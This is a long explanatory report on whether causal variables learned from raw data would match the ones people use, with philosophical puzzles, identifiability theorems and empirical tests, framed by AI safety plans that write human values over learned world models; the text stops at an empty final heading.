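# Would a machine that learns causes from raw data use variables people recognize?

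## Causal variables and the plan to write human values over them

A causal model describes a system as a set of variables and the influences among them. Economists, doctors and engineers use such models to predict the effect of changing a tax, a dose or the setting of a valve. They nearly always choose the variables themselves, from the vocabulary of their field, and then ask which ones cause which. In causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to have a computer find both the variables and the relations among them from raw data such as video. Whether people would recognize those variables matters for AI safety because several plans for controlling capable AI systems require people to state what they want in terms of a causal model that a machine has learned.

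### Variables, equations and interventions

A house with a thermostat is enough to show the parts. Let S be the thermostat's setting, E the room temperature at six in the evening, H the heater (1 for on, 0 for off) and T the room temperature at seven. Two equations describe the house:

- H = 1 if E is below S, otherwise 0
- T = E + 4H − 1 + N

The room loses one degree in an hour and the heater adds four. N is a noise term, which stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as somebody opening a window. A structural causal model is a set of equations of this sort, one per variable, each computing its variable from the direct causes plus an independent noise term. (The heater's noise happens to be zero here, and S and E have no causes inside the model, so noise alone fixes them.)

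On an evening when E is 17 and S is 20, the heater comes on and the room reaches about 20 degrees. If someone unplugs the heater, H = 0 replaces the equation for H, the equation for T stays the same, and the room falls to about 16. Unplugging the heater is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) likewise defines an intervention as overriding one variable's equation and leaving the others unchanged. Seeing the heater running is evidence that the room was cold at six, but not if someone forced it on. A causal variable is a quantity that is a cause or effect in a model like this one and that someone could in principle set from outside.

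Even in this small case, the causal claims depend on which variables are listed. S is a direct cause of H only because the list omits the relay inside the thermostat. If the list included the relay, S would act on H through it.

### From a table to a camera

Classical causal discovery starts from a table whose columns a person has chosen. Each row might be one evening, with columns for S, E, H and T, and the software infers from the numbers which columns influence which. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues observe in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that most work on causality starts with the variables already given, and that the choice of what to measure reflects a good deal of prior knowledge.

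If a camera in the corner of the room replaces the table, each 640 by 480 colour image is a list of 921,600 numbers, none of which represents the heater. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that robots routinely face this problem because they observe only low-level quantities such as pixels. The usual formal set-up, given in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), assumes that the observation X is produced by a few latent variables Z, which nobody observes directly and a method has to infer from the data. An unknown function g maps Z to X, so that X = g(Z), and never sends two different values of Z to the same X. Causal discovery then needs an extra step. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that one must settle which latent coordinates the observations distinguish at all before asking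 which latent variable causes which.

A trained network's representation is the numbers it computes from its input and uses for its output. A trained system's world model is its internal account of how its environment is arranged and changes, which it uses to predict or plan. People use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of dynamics, and adds that a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A model that serves its purpose well may therefore omit things that matter to people.

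Data alone does not determine which variables a machine learns. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) restates the known result that infinitely many representations fit the same observations equally well. Which one a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some explanations over others. Whether its variables resemble human ones therefore depends heavily on whether its biases resemble human biases.

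### What counts as a match

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states a common standard of success for causal representation learning. Each learned variable must be an invertible function of exactly one of the variables that generated the data, though the variables may be learned in any order. In symbols, Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j)), where Z are the learned variables, Z* are the generating variables, π is a reordering and each ψ_j is invertible. For example, a method that learns temperature in Fahrenheit meets this standard if the generating variable was temperature in Celsius. A looser and often more realistic standard requires the method only to recover groups of variables, and lets it mix the variables within each group.

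Li and colleagues measure success against the variables that generated the data, which may not be the ones people use. The same standard can still be applied to people's variables. The machine's variables match people's if each variable people use corresponds to one machine variable in this reversible way, and setting one has the same effects as setting the other. The machine's variables can fail to match people's in three ways.

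A *recoding* carries the same information in different coordinates. People in a two-room house keep track of the kitchen temperature k and the bedroom temperature b. A machine might store the mean m = (k + b)/2 and the difference d = k − b. The machine can still compute both room temperatures, since k = m + d/2 and b = m − d/2, but neither of its variables is the bedroom temperature. Raising m while holding d fixed means heating both rooms equally.

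In a *difference of grain*, one set of variables merges states that the other keeps apart. A machine that stores only "below the setting" or "above it" merges a room at 5 degrees with a room at 15. A machine could also use finer variables than people do, since a complete list of the positions and speeds of the air molecules separates countless states that people lump together as "20 degrees". Temperature is here a macro-variable, a coarse variable that groups many detailed states having the same effect. It can be calculated from the detailed state, but recovering the detailed state from it requires more data. Schölkopf and colleagues hold that the right grain depends on the tasks and on which interventions are available, so there is no single correct level for a machine to find. Researchers have mostly had an expert suggest a coarse model and then tested whether a detailed system implements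 it. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) instead presents a method that learns the coarse model directly from the detailed measurements, without limiting the result to an expert's vocabulary.

A *missing counterpart* is a variable on one side that cannot be computed from the variables on the other. For example, the people in the house may care whether their lodger agreed to have the heating off at night, but this cannot be computed from the variables in a model learned from thermometer and heater logs. Missing counterparts are not sharply separated from differences of grain, because a coarse variable also fails to determine a finer one. It seems best to use "missing counterpart" only when the other side lacks even a coarse version of the variable.

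### The plan and its second step

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, list a number of safety proposals that need an accurate predictive model of an AI system and its environment. Some would use the model to check that a plan is safe before anyone carries it out, others to predict human responses or to build concepts such as harm and deception into the system's decisions. The proposals differ a lot in detail. Reduced to a skeleton, the version that matters here runs as follows:

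1. Learn a causal model of the world from sensory data.
2. Find, in that model, the variables people care about.
3. Write over those variables which outcomes are acceptable.
4. Choose actions by that standard.

Step 3 produces a specification, a precise statement of which states or histories of a world model are acceptable. For example, "Nobody in the house is ever in a room below 16 degrees" would be a specification once somebody has located the variables for people, rooms and temperatures.

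This report's question concerns step 2. The other steps are also hard, because the model may be wrong, people disagree about values, and planning in a large model takes a lot of computation. But step 2 can fail without any outward sign. The model may predict well and the specification may read well even though the variable behind the word "nobody" tracks warm upright shapes rather than people.

### Why expect a causal model at all

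If capable agents could run on trained habit alone, step 1 might have nothing to work with. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model. Opponents of this view often cite the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which they read as showing that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, explain that this reading overstates the theorem, which shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could be trivial.

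The better argument is about changed conditions. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already been treated cannot rely on correlations from the old ward. Richens and Everitt argue that to keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

They turn this into a theorem about an agent that makes one decision, for a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent learns how the environment has changed and must do well under every change in a large class. The class contains every "local" intervention, which fixes, shifts or otherwise transforms a variable without regard to the others, and every random mixture of such interventions.

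A simple example shows why good behaviour under such changes reveals the causal model. Suppose an agent earns 1 for guessing correctly whether the heater in a house is on, and the heater is on 80% of the time. The agent is then told that, with probability q, someone has switched the heater off. The best guess stays "on" while (1 − q) × 0.8 exceeds one half, so it changes at q = 0.375. An observer who knows the payoff and sees where the guess changes can calculate the original probability that the heater is on, 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. The observer then repeats the test with the thermostat held at 18 degrees. If the guess now changes at about q = 0.17, that probability has dropped to 0.6, and the observer has learned that the thermostat's setting influences the heater.

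Richens and Everitt generalize this procedure. For almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions, the optimal policies under all these interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the payoff. If an agent falls short of the optimum by a small amount (its regret), its policies still reveal an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. The result assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves and that the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that affect its payoff. The second assumption excludes most robotics and control, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend there.

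Richens and colleagues took up agents that act over many steps in 2025. Their environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities P of moving from state to state under each action. The agent sees the whole state and can pursue goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. To extract P, they give the agent either-or goals: try this action in this state many times, and commit in advance to "at most k successes" or "more than k". The value of k at which the agent changes its commitment gives P away. The error of the estimate is at most

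√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. So an agent that is competent over long horizons must model P accurately, even if it fails fairly often. The paper also proves that nothing about P can be inferred from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly as 1/√n.

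An agent that handles new goals can do without some of the causal knowledge that an agent facing new conditions must have. This is because transition probabilities generally do not reveal which of two variables influenced the other if both changed within the same time step.

None of this settles whether people would recognize the variables. In the worked example that accompanies their proof, Richens and Everitt state that they assume knowledge of the set of environment variables. The interventions are changes to those variables, and the recovered graph connects them. An investigator who described the two-room house by its mean and difference, and the shifts as changes to those, would get back a model over mean and difference, so long as that description was itself a valid causal model. Richens and Everitt remark that a suitable set of variables always exists, but not that only one does, and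 different sets can describe the same system. Their claim that "we can always extract an interpretable causal model" from a sufficiently capable and robust controller is therefore too strong as it stands, because the extracted model is only as interpretable as the variables the investigator started with.

The investigator also supplies the states in the 2025 theorem. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they recover the environment's dynamics, not the subjective model the agent uses to choose its actions. To recover that model, they must also assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to it.

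Later work relaxes the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and requires competence on a narrower set of goals. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes good performance only on average, and comes closest to the question of variables. It shows that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same family of prediction tasks, and their memories draw no distinctions beyond those the tasks require, then their memories must agree up to an invertible recoding. This result does not carry over directly to a person and a machine, because they do not face the same tasks and human memory surely draws distinctions its tasks do not require. The agreement also concerns the memory state as a whole, so it would hold between the household that thinks in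 kitchens and bedrooms and the machine that stores means and differences, even though they use different variables.

Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can prove that an agent must draw a distinction its tasks never test. For example, if a heating controller's score depends only on warmth and fuel, its memory can be optimal without recording whether the lodger agreed.

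## Different sets of causal variables that describe one system

A household can describe its heating by the temperature of each of two rooms, while a machine can use the mean of the two temperatures and the difference between them. Although both descriptions can predict the same temperatures, people are inclined to treat the household's variables as the real ones and the machine's as a convoluted version of them. Philosophers discussed this inclination long before machine learning, in a puzzle about colour words.

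### Grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue". In one version, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. An emerald first dug up in 2051 would be green according to the first generalization and blue according to the second.

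Whether the definition of a color word has to mention a date depends on the vocabulary used to define it. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define green, as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so the date in grue's definition doesn't show that grue is more artificial. Goodman instead favored "green" because people have long used it to make predictions and have not used "grue". That record reflects human habits, which a machine with a different history need not share.

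### Spirtes's particles and Eberhardt's extension

The philosopher Peter Spirtes found a similar symmetry among causal variables. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers a population of pairs of particles on a line. Each particle stays where it is unless something moves it, and the starting positions P1 and P2 are independent standard normal variables. A second observer could describe each pair by

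C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2.

C and D contain the same information as the positions P1 and P2, since P1 = (2C − D)/3 and P2 = (2D − C)/3. The two pairs also follow similar laws. In each pair, both variables stay constant over time and neither affects the other.

The observers disagree about what counts as changing one variable. Suppose P1 = 2 and P2 = 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. If the first observer moves the first particle to 0 and leaves the second alone, C changes to 3 and D to 6, so both of the second observer's variables change. If the second observer instead sets C to 4 and holds D at 8, the first particle moves to 0 and the second to 4, which the first observer counts as two changes.

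Across the population, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other. They have no hidden common cause either. The positions do not cause C and D, because C and D describe the same facts in another notation. C and D therefore violate the causal Markov assumption, which implies that causally unconnected variables are statistically independent. The positions satisfy the assumption, but Spirtes points out that in linear systems with normal distributions, infinitely many other sets of variables do too.

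Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, takes Spirtes's result to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables, and extends it to linear structural equation models in general. In these models each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. The algebra behind such redescriptions is short. Write x_t for the values of all the variables at step t, B for the matrix of weights and e for the errors, which stay constant while the system settles:

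x_t = Bx_{t−1} + e.

For any invertible matrix T, the new variables y = Tx obey

y_t = (TBT⁻¹)y_{t−1} + Te.

This is also a linear model, with different weights and errors. TBT⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as B, so the redescribed system settles whenever the original does. The new errors are usually correlated, even if the old ones were independent. Eberhardt leaves open whether his result holds for models that draw fresh errors at every step.

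Describing a simple system with different variables can make it look complicated. In another of Spirtes's examples, the only causal relation is that A causes B. If the variables are instead 2A + B and A + 2B, the settled system becomes a feedback loop in which each variable depends on the other. Spirtes concludes that the "wrong" variables make causal inference much harder. At the time of writing, he knew of no provably reliable method for discovering causal graphs with both loops and correlated errors.

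### A case where the unfamiliar variables are simpler

The complication can also run the other way. Suppose the kitchen and bedroom temperatures in the two-room house vary independently, and let X1 and X2 be their deviations from normal, scaled to be standard normal variables. A thermometer in the hall picks up heat from both rooms, so its reading is Z = X1 + X2 + N, where N is independent noise. Now define

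Y1 = (X1 + X2)/√2 and Y2 = (X1 − X2)/√2.

Y1 and Y2 are the machine's mean and difference, apart from scaling. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var X1 − Var X2)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So Y1 and Y2, like X1 and X2, are independent standard normal variables, and Z = √2·Y1 + N. The hall reading has two causes in the household's description and one in the machine's.

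Solving for the old variables gives X1 = (Y1 + Y2)/√2 and X2 = (Y1 − Y2)/√2, which show how setting Y1 affects the rooms.

| Action | Change in X1 | Change in X2 | Change in Y1 | Change in Y2 | Change in Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise Y1 by √2, hold Y2 fixed | +1 | +1 | +1.41 | 0 | +2 |
| Raise X1 by 1, hold X2 fixed | +1 | 0 | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1 |

Both descriptions predict both rows correctly. An intervention on one variable in the machine's description is a coordinated intervention on two variables in the household's, and vice versa.

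Y1 and Y2 are one of infinitely many such pairs, because a plot of X1 against X2 is a round cloud, and rotating the axes by any angle gives another pair of independent standard normal variables. Locatello and colleagues later used a similar freedom to prove an impossibility theorem about learning separate factors from unlabelled data. Independent variables produce a round cloud only when they are normally distributed, though. If the two temperatures were spread evenly over a range, the cloud would be a square, and an extreme value of Y1 would force Y2 to be close to zero. The rotated variables would then be dependent, which would be evidence for using the room temperatures instead.

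### Would interventions or simplicity settle it?

Eberhardt examines how far two considerations could help to choose among such descriptions: what someone can intervene on, and which causal system is simpler. When he considers interventions, he assumes for the sake of argument that the system settles after each one. He reasons that if even the resulting distributions do not identify the variables, this approach cannot work for systems that do not settle.

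Spirtes gives the best case for using interventions to choose between sets of variables. The two particles are in different places. Changing C while holding D fixed means moving both at once by matching amounts, and no reliable mechanism could do that without a signal faster than light, whereas moving one particle is easy. So in this example the positions have a good claim to be the right variables.

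Spirtes doubts that the argument applies to the fields where people mostly do causal inference. Gross domestic product and inflation do not occupy separate regions of space, and neither do two personality traits. Laws, drugs and therapies may act on a mixture of the variables that scientists have named, and usually nobody knows this beforehand. Predictions about an intervention also hold whether or not anyone can make it happen on purpose.

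In the house, the heating equipment determines which variables are easy to control. If each radiator has its own valve, X1 and X2 are easy to set separately. If the only control is a boiler that warms both rooms equally, it sets Y1 without changing Y2. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) defines a causal graph as valid relative to a chosen set of elementary actions on the system. In one of its examples, K_j is the number of balls labelled j in an urn. Given the example's elementary actions, raising K_j without changing the other counts takes j operations, and the counts have causal relations that few people would have guessed. A robot whose actuators differ from human hands could thus arrive at different causal variables from ours without making a mistake.

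It would also be circular to identify single-variable interventions first and then use them to choose the variables, because whether an action is an intervention on X1 alone depends on what else is in the list of variables, as Spirtes notes. Even when the list is fixed, the causal structure may remain underdetermined after every possible experiment, as in a case Eberhardt presents in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013).

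In the rotated example, the machine's variables give the simpler graph, but this depends on which effects the model includes. Suppose the kitchen also has a thermometer, which reads X1 plus noise. The household's graph then has three arrows, two into the hall reading and one into the kitchen reading. The machine's graph also has three, because the kitchen reading depends on both Y1 and Y2. If a bedroom thermometer is added, the household's graph has four arrows and the machine's has five. A preference for few arrows therefore favours human variables only if the machine has to account for enough of the things that people measure.

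### Woodward's criteria

Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them. Interventions on a variable should have unambiguous effects, and each variable should be one that can be set independently of the others. The relations among the variables should be stable, meaning they hold when circumstances change, and the causal graph should be sparse. Other things being equal, people should also be able to manipulate and measure the variables in practice.

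Woodward anticipates the objection that the last criterion is too human-centred. He replies that physics explains why agents of human size can control the pressure of a gas but not some arbitrary function of its molecules. A machine working at the same scale is subject to the same physics, which is a reason to expect some overlap between its variables and human ones. This argument does not help with the two rooms, because both pairs of variables are large, stable, measurable and can be set independently, and sparseness depends on the thermometers.

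The criteria also depend on the goal. Woodward holds that it is an objective matter which variables serve the goal of causal explanation, but an investigator who wants only prediction may choose others. A network trained only to predict the next frame of a video is in the same position as that investigator. If it learns good causal variables, it will be because they happened to help with prediction.

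Other philosophers expect less from such criteria. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables", and that the considerations guiding the choice usually don't single one out, though they help a modeller defend some choices and criticize others. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's earlier account of causal explanation doesn't effectively constrain its variables, and so cannot show that the abstract explanations of biology or psychology are ever the best ones. Woodward's criteria do constrain the choice of variables, but sometimes not enough, as in the example of the two rooms.

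### When the familiar variable is the poor one

So far the familiar variables have been at least as good as the alternatives, except for an extra arrow, but sometimes they are worse. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes a hypothetical case, with invented probabilities, in which researchers treat total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease when it is the sum of LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

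| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In this population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 48%. Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk of heart disease is 10% if the treatment produces high HDL and low LDL, and 80% if it produces low HDL and high LDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium is therefore an *ambiguous intervention*, meaning that people can carry it out in different ways that have different effects.

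A randomized trial would not reveal the problem, because it would measure only the effect of the treatment the researchers used. Nothing in the data would show that another treatment with the same effect on total cholesterol might have the opposite result. Redescribing the particles did not cause this problem, because C and D together kept all the information. Total cholesterol combines two variables and loses information, so it is a coarser description rather than a recoding. A machine that tracked the two components separately would have had better variables, even though doctors of the time would have had no names for them.

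Merging variables is harmless when the merged states have the same effect. In a second version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines set the risk of heart disease at 30% for both ways of having medium cholesterol. Changing total cholesterol then has a definite effect on that risk. But it still has no definite effect on another illness that only HDL causes, so whether a coarse variable is good enough depends on the effect being studied. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, turn this into a rule for constructing macro-variables.

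Epidemiologists and philosophers disagree about when an intervention is well-defined. The statistician Paul Holland accepted as causes only things that could be treatments in an experiment, such as drugs or diets, which excluded attributes such as obesity. Others require consistency, meaning that every way of setting X to a given value leads to the same distribution of outcomes. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, finds Holland's rule too strict, since scientists routinely and successfully treat mass and chemical composition as causes. In Dong's view, the consistency requirement fails to distinguish two reasons why studies of X may disagree. X may have no single effect, as with cholesterol, or one of the interventions may also have affected the outcome by another route. Dong considers only the first a reason to give up the variable.

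Dong's own test requires that the effect of X on Y be reasonably definite under ideal interventions that are at least conceivable, and that the available intervention allow researchers to identify that effect. When a merged variable fails badly, Dong recommends replacing it with its parts. Holding HDL fixed while changing total cholesterol does not solve the problem, because that is simply an intervention on LDL. But coarse variables are often easier to measure and apply more widely than their parts. Biodiversity, for example, can affect an ecosystem's stability in different ways depending on how its species interact, yet ecologists can still treat it as a cause if they compare ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways.

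Dong relies on background knowledge, such as knowing that cholesterol has two components, but a machine starting from raw data has to find the components itself. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2022) shows that ill-defined variables also mislead standard methods of causal discovery, and proposes detecting them by breaking the data down into statistically independent components. That can work only if the data support one set of components over the others, and in the rotated example they do not, because the data form a round cloud.

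## What must be assumed to recover causal variables from raw data

A learner that starts from images has more freedom in choosing variables than one that starts from thermometer readings, because it must also work out how the variables produce the images. Causal representation learning assumes that a structural causal model generates latent variables Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d) and that an unknown function g turns them into the raw data, X = g(Z). The learner has to recover Z and the causal graph connecting its components from X alone. For the two-room house, Z might be the two room temperatures and X a picture from a thermal camera.

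Let ξ be any invertible map of the latent values, such as a rotation. Then

X = g(Z) = (g ∘ ξ⁻¹)(ξ(Z)),

so a model with latent variables ξ(Z) and the function g ∘ ξ⁻¹ produces exactly the same pictures. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, note that without restrictions on the functions and distributions allowed, this alone makes the latent variables unidentifiable. A theorem of identifiability works by ruling out most choices of ξ. According to a review by Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, researchers can do this by restricting the form of the model or by collecting data from several environments.

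### Locatello's theorem and 12,000 trained models

In the late 2010s many researchers hoped to do without either remedy and tried to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images alone. In such a representation, a change to one underlying factor changes one learned variable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning one this way is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose the underlying factors, Z, have two or more independent components with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(Z) has the same distribution as Z, yet almost everywhere each component of f(Z) depends on every component of Z. Z and f(Z) can produce the same images, so no representation learned from those images can be disentangled with respect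 to both.

For normally distributed variables, f can be the rotation of the two room temperatures. The theorem also covers evenly spread temperatures, where a plain rotation would be detectable because it would tilt the square cloud. The construction therefore bends the axes first. It replaces each temperature by its percentile, and each percentile by the matching value of a standard normal variable, which makes the cloud round. It then rotates the cloud by 45 degrees and reverses the replacement. On a scale from 0 to 1, a kitchen at 0.9 and a bedroom at 0.5 become (0.82, 0.82). If the bedroom warms to 0.9, the new pair is (0.97, 0.50), so both new variables change although only one room did. The new variables are again independent and evenly spread. The shape of the cloud can therefore distinguish between descriptions only if g is not free to bend the axes.

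The theorem assumes independent factors, while causal variables usually depend on one another. The same ambiguity still arises for causal variables, because every variable in a structural causal model is a function of independent noise terms. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors. They also acknowledged that real data may have structure that well-chosen inductive biases could exploit.

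Their experiments tested whether the popular methods had such biases. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image to a few numbers (here ten) and another reconstructs the image from them. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models, running each method on seven sets of simple images at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

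Researchers also could not identify the good runs without knowing the true factors. Locatello and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on one data set, then tested them on a different data set with a different score. The resulting models did at least as well as randomly selected ones in 54.9% of trials, barely better than chance. These percentages describe small models from 2018, but the theorem applies to models of any size.

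### What extra information can do

One remedy is to restrict which observations each latent variable affects. Moran and Aragam describe linear models in which every latent variable has at least two "anchor features", measurements that depend on it alone. Two thermometers in the kitchen and two in the bedroom would be anchors for the room temperatures. Because someone placed each thermometer in one room, the restriction allows the room temperatures as variables and excludes the rotated description, in which each thermometer depends on both variables.

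Another restriction is that the latent variables have independent support, meaning that the values one variable can take do not depend on the values of the others. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves that this restriction, together with conditions on g, identifies the variables up to order, shift and scale from observational data alone.

Most of the theory relies on several environments, which are data sets collected under different conditions while g stays the same. The simplest case is an intervention on one variable. Take the kitchen and bedroom temperatures k and b again as independent standard normal variables, with m = (k + b)/√2 and d = (k − b)/√2 as the machine's alternative. Suppose a second batch of pictures comes from a week when the kitchen window was loose, so that the standard deviation of k doubled. For any picture, the learner can compare how probable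 it is in each batch. The function g distorts both batches in the same way and cancels out of the comparison, which leaves

log(p_loose/p_normal) = (3/8)k² − log 2.

This depends on k alone. In the machine's variables, the first term is (3/16)(m + d)², which depends on both m and d. So a learner that assumes each new batch reflects a change to just one variable must reject m and d. A network trained to distinguish the two batches estimates this ratio directly from the pictures.

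Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, turned this idea into a general theorem and a learning method. The theorem assumes the following:

1. The function g is differentiable and never sends two latent values to the same observation (together with a mild technical condition).
2. The latent variables follow a linear structural causal model with normally distributed noise and no loops.
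3. Each additional data set comes from an intervention on one latent variable that cuts it off from all its causes.
4. Every latent variable is the target of at least one intervention.

If two models that meet these assumptions, with latent variables Z and Z̃, produce the same data in every environment, they have the same number of latent variables. In each environment, Z̃ has the same distribution as PΛZ, where Λ multiplies each variable by a non-zero number and P reorders them. Their causal graphs match after the same reordering. This result requires knowing which data set is the baseline, but not which variable each intervention targeted.

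The third assumption is needed to recover the full graph and the variables themselves. If the interventions merely alter a variable's dependence on its causes, Buchholz and colleagues can recover only which variables are ancestors of which. The fourth is needed too. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) points out that recovery up to order and scale requires at least one intervention on each latent variable. The linear model is easier to drop. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves a similar result without it for two latent variables, given one perfect intervention on each and some further conditions.

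Another approach uses paired views, which are two records of the same moments. Suppose a thermal camera's picture depends on the temperatures of the kitchen and another room, while a thermometer's reading depends only on the kitchen's. The two records share only the kitchen temperature, so a method trained to extract what they have in common should recover it, up to an invertible function. When the records share several variables, the method recovers them only as a block, without separating them from one another.

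Researchers can also assume that changes are sparse, meaning that few variables change between one observation and the next. If people adjust one radiator at a time, most pairs of successive pictures differ in only one of k and b but in both m and d. A learner built to favor descriptions with few changes would choose the room temperatures.

### Why the guarantee comes without names

Even a learner that satisfies Buchholz and colleagues' theorem ends up with "variable 1" and "variable 2" and cannot determine which is the kitchen. Swapping the two labels, with a matching change to g, leaves every picture in every environment unchanged, so more data of the same kind cannot show which label belongs to the kitchen. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing which interventions had the same target is equivalent to knowing the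 targets up to a reordering of the variables, so that information does not identify the kitchen either. Because Λ may contain negative numbers, the learner may also assign lower values to warmer rooms. Somebody has to look at what each variable does and name it.

A more serious gap is that the theorem recovers whichever variables the interventions act on one at a time, and these need not be the variables people use. Suppose the environments come from a boiler that warms both rooms equally and a heat pump that moves heat from one room to the other. When the boiler runs erratically, only the distribution of the mean temperature m changes, and when the heat pump does, only that of the difference d changes. The assumptions then hold for m and d, so the theorem guarantees that the learner will find these rather than the two room temperatures.

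Even when people design an intervention in the laboratory, it may not act on exactly one latent variable. Moran and Aragam give the example of Perturb-Seq, a technique in which biologists disrupt chosen genes in cells and measure the activity of thousands of others. The latent variables in such data would be programs of genes that act together, whose biological function a researcher then tries to interpret. Switching off one gene does not necessarily intervene on exactly one program.

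### A test with lamps and polarizers

Researchers mostly test these methods on synthetic data that they generate to fit their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a physical device instead. Their "light tunnel" has a lamp with red, green and blue brightness controls, two rotating polarizing filters, a camera, and sensors for light and angle. The three brightness levels and two filter angles are the five factors that a method should recover. An ordinary network can be trained with labels to recover all five from the pictures, so the pictures contain the necessary information.

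Gamella and colleagues first tested the method that Buchholz and colleagues had proposed. They drew the five settings from a linear causal model, intervened on each in turn, and collected 10,000 pictures in each of six environments. They measured success by the mean correlation between learned and true factors, which is 1 for perfect recovery. The method scored 0.285 on these pictures and 0.891 on pictures from a noise-free simulator of the same tunnel. The graphs it recovered from the real pictures varied widely between five runs and differed from the true graph by 7.6 arrows on average, compared with 2 for the simulated pictures.

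Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the real device, such as flicker in the lamp. Buchholz and colleagues' theory extends to noise that is simply added to the observation, but the implementation assumes no noise, and the tunnel's noise is not simply additive.

The second method, which used paired views, recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover a filter's angle from the camera and that filter's angle sensor, even though the sensor tracks the angle almost perfectly. The third, CITRIS, works on sequences and is given the target of the intervention at each step. Its learned variables predicted their assigned factors with an average R² of 0.09, where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.12 on the simulated data, so the noise of a real device cannot be the main reason. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that unsuitable network architectures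 or too little data caused these two methods' poor results. They also left out a step in the original CITRIS procedure that uses the true factors to select models, because a practitioner would not have those factors.

The amount of light that reaches the camera varies with cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the filter angles, so it depends on the difference between them. Only reflections around the edge of the picture reveal each angle separately. A learner that stored the difference instead of each angle would capture most of what the filters do to the picture but still get a poor score. Nobody has shown that this happened, though Gamella and colleagues suspect that the way the pictures encode the angles caused the poor results.

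The test is informative mainly when a method fails. If a method cannot find five factors in a tightly controlled box, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on ordinary video. The test covers only one device and three methods, and because a computer chose the settings, it cannot show whether real latent variables follow the assumed causal models.

### Who chose the true factors

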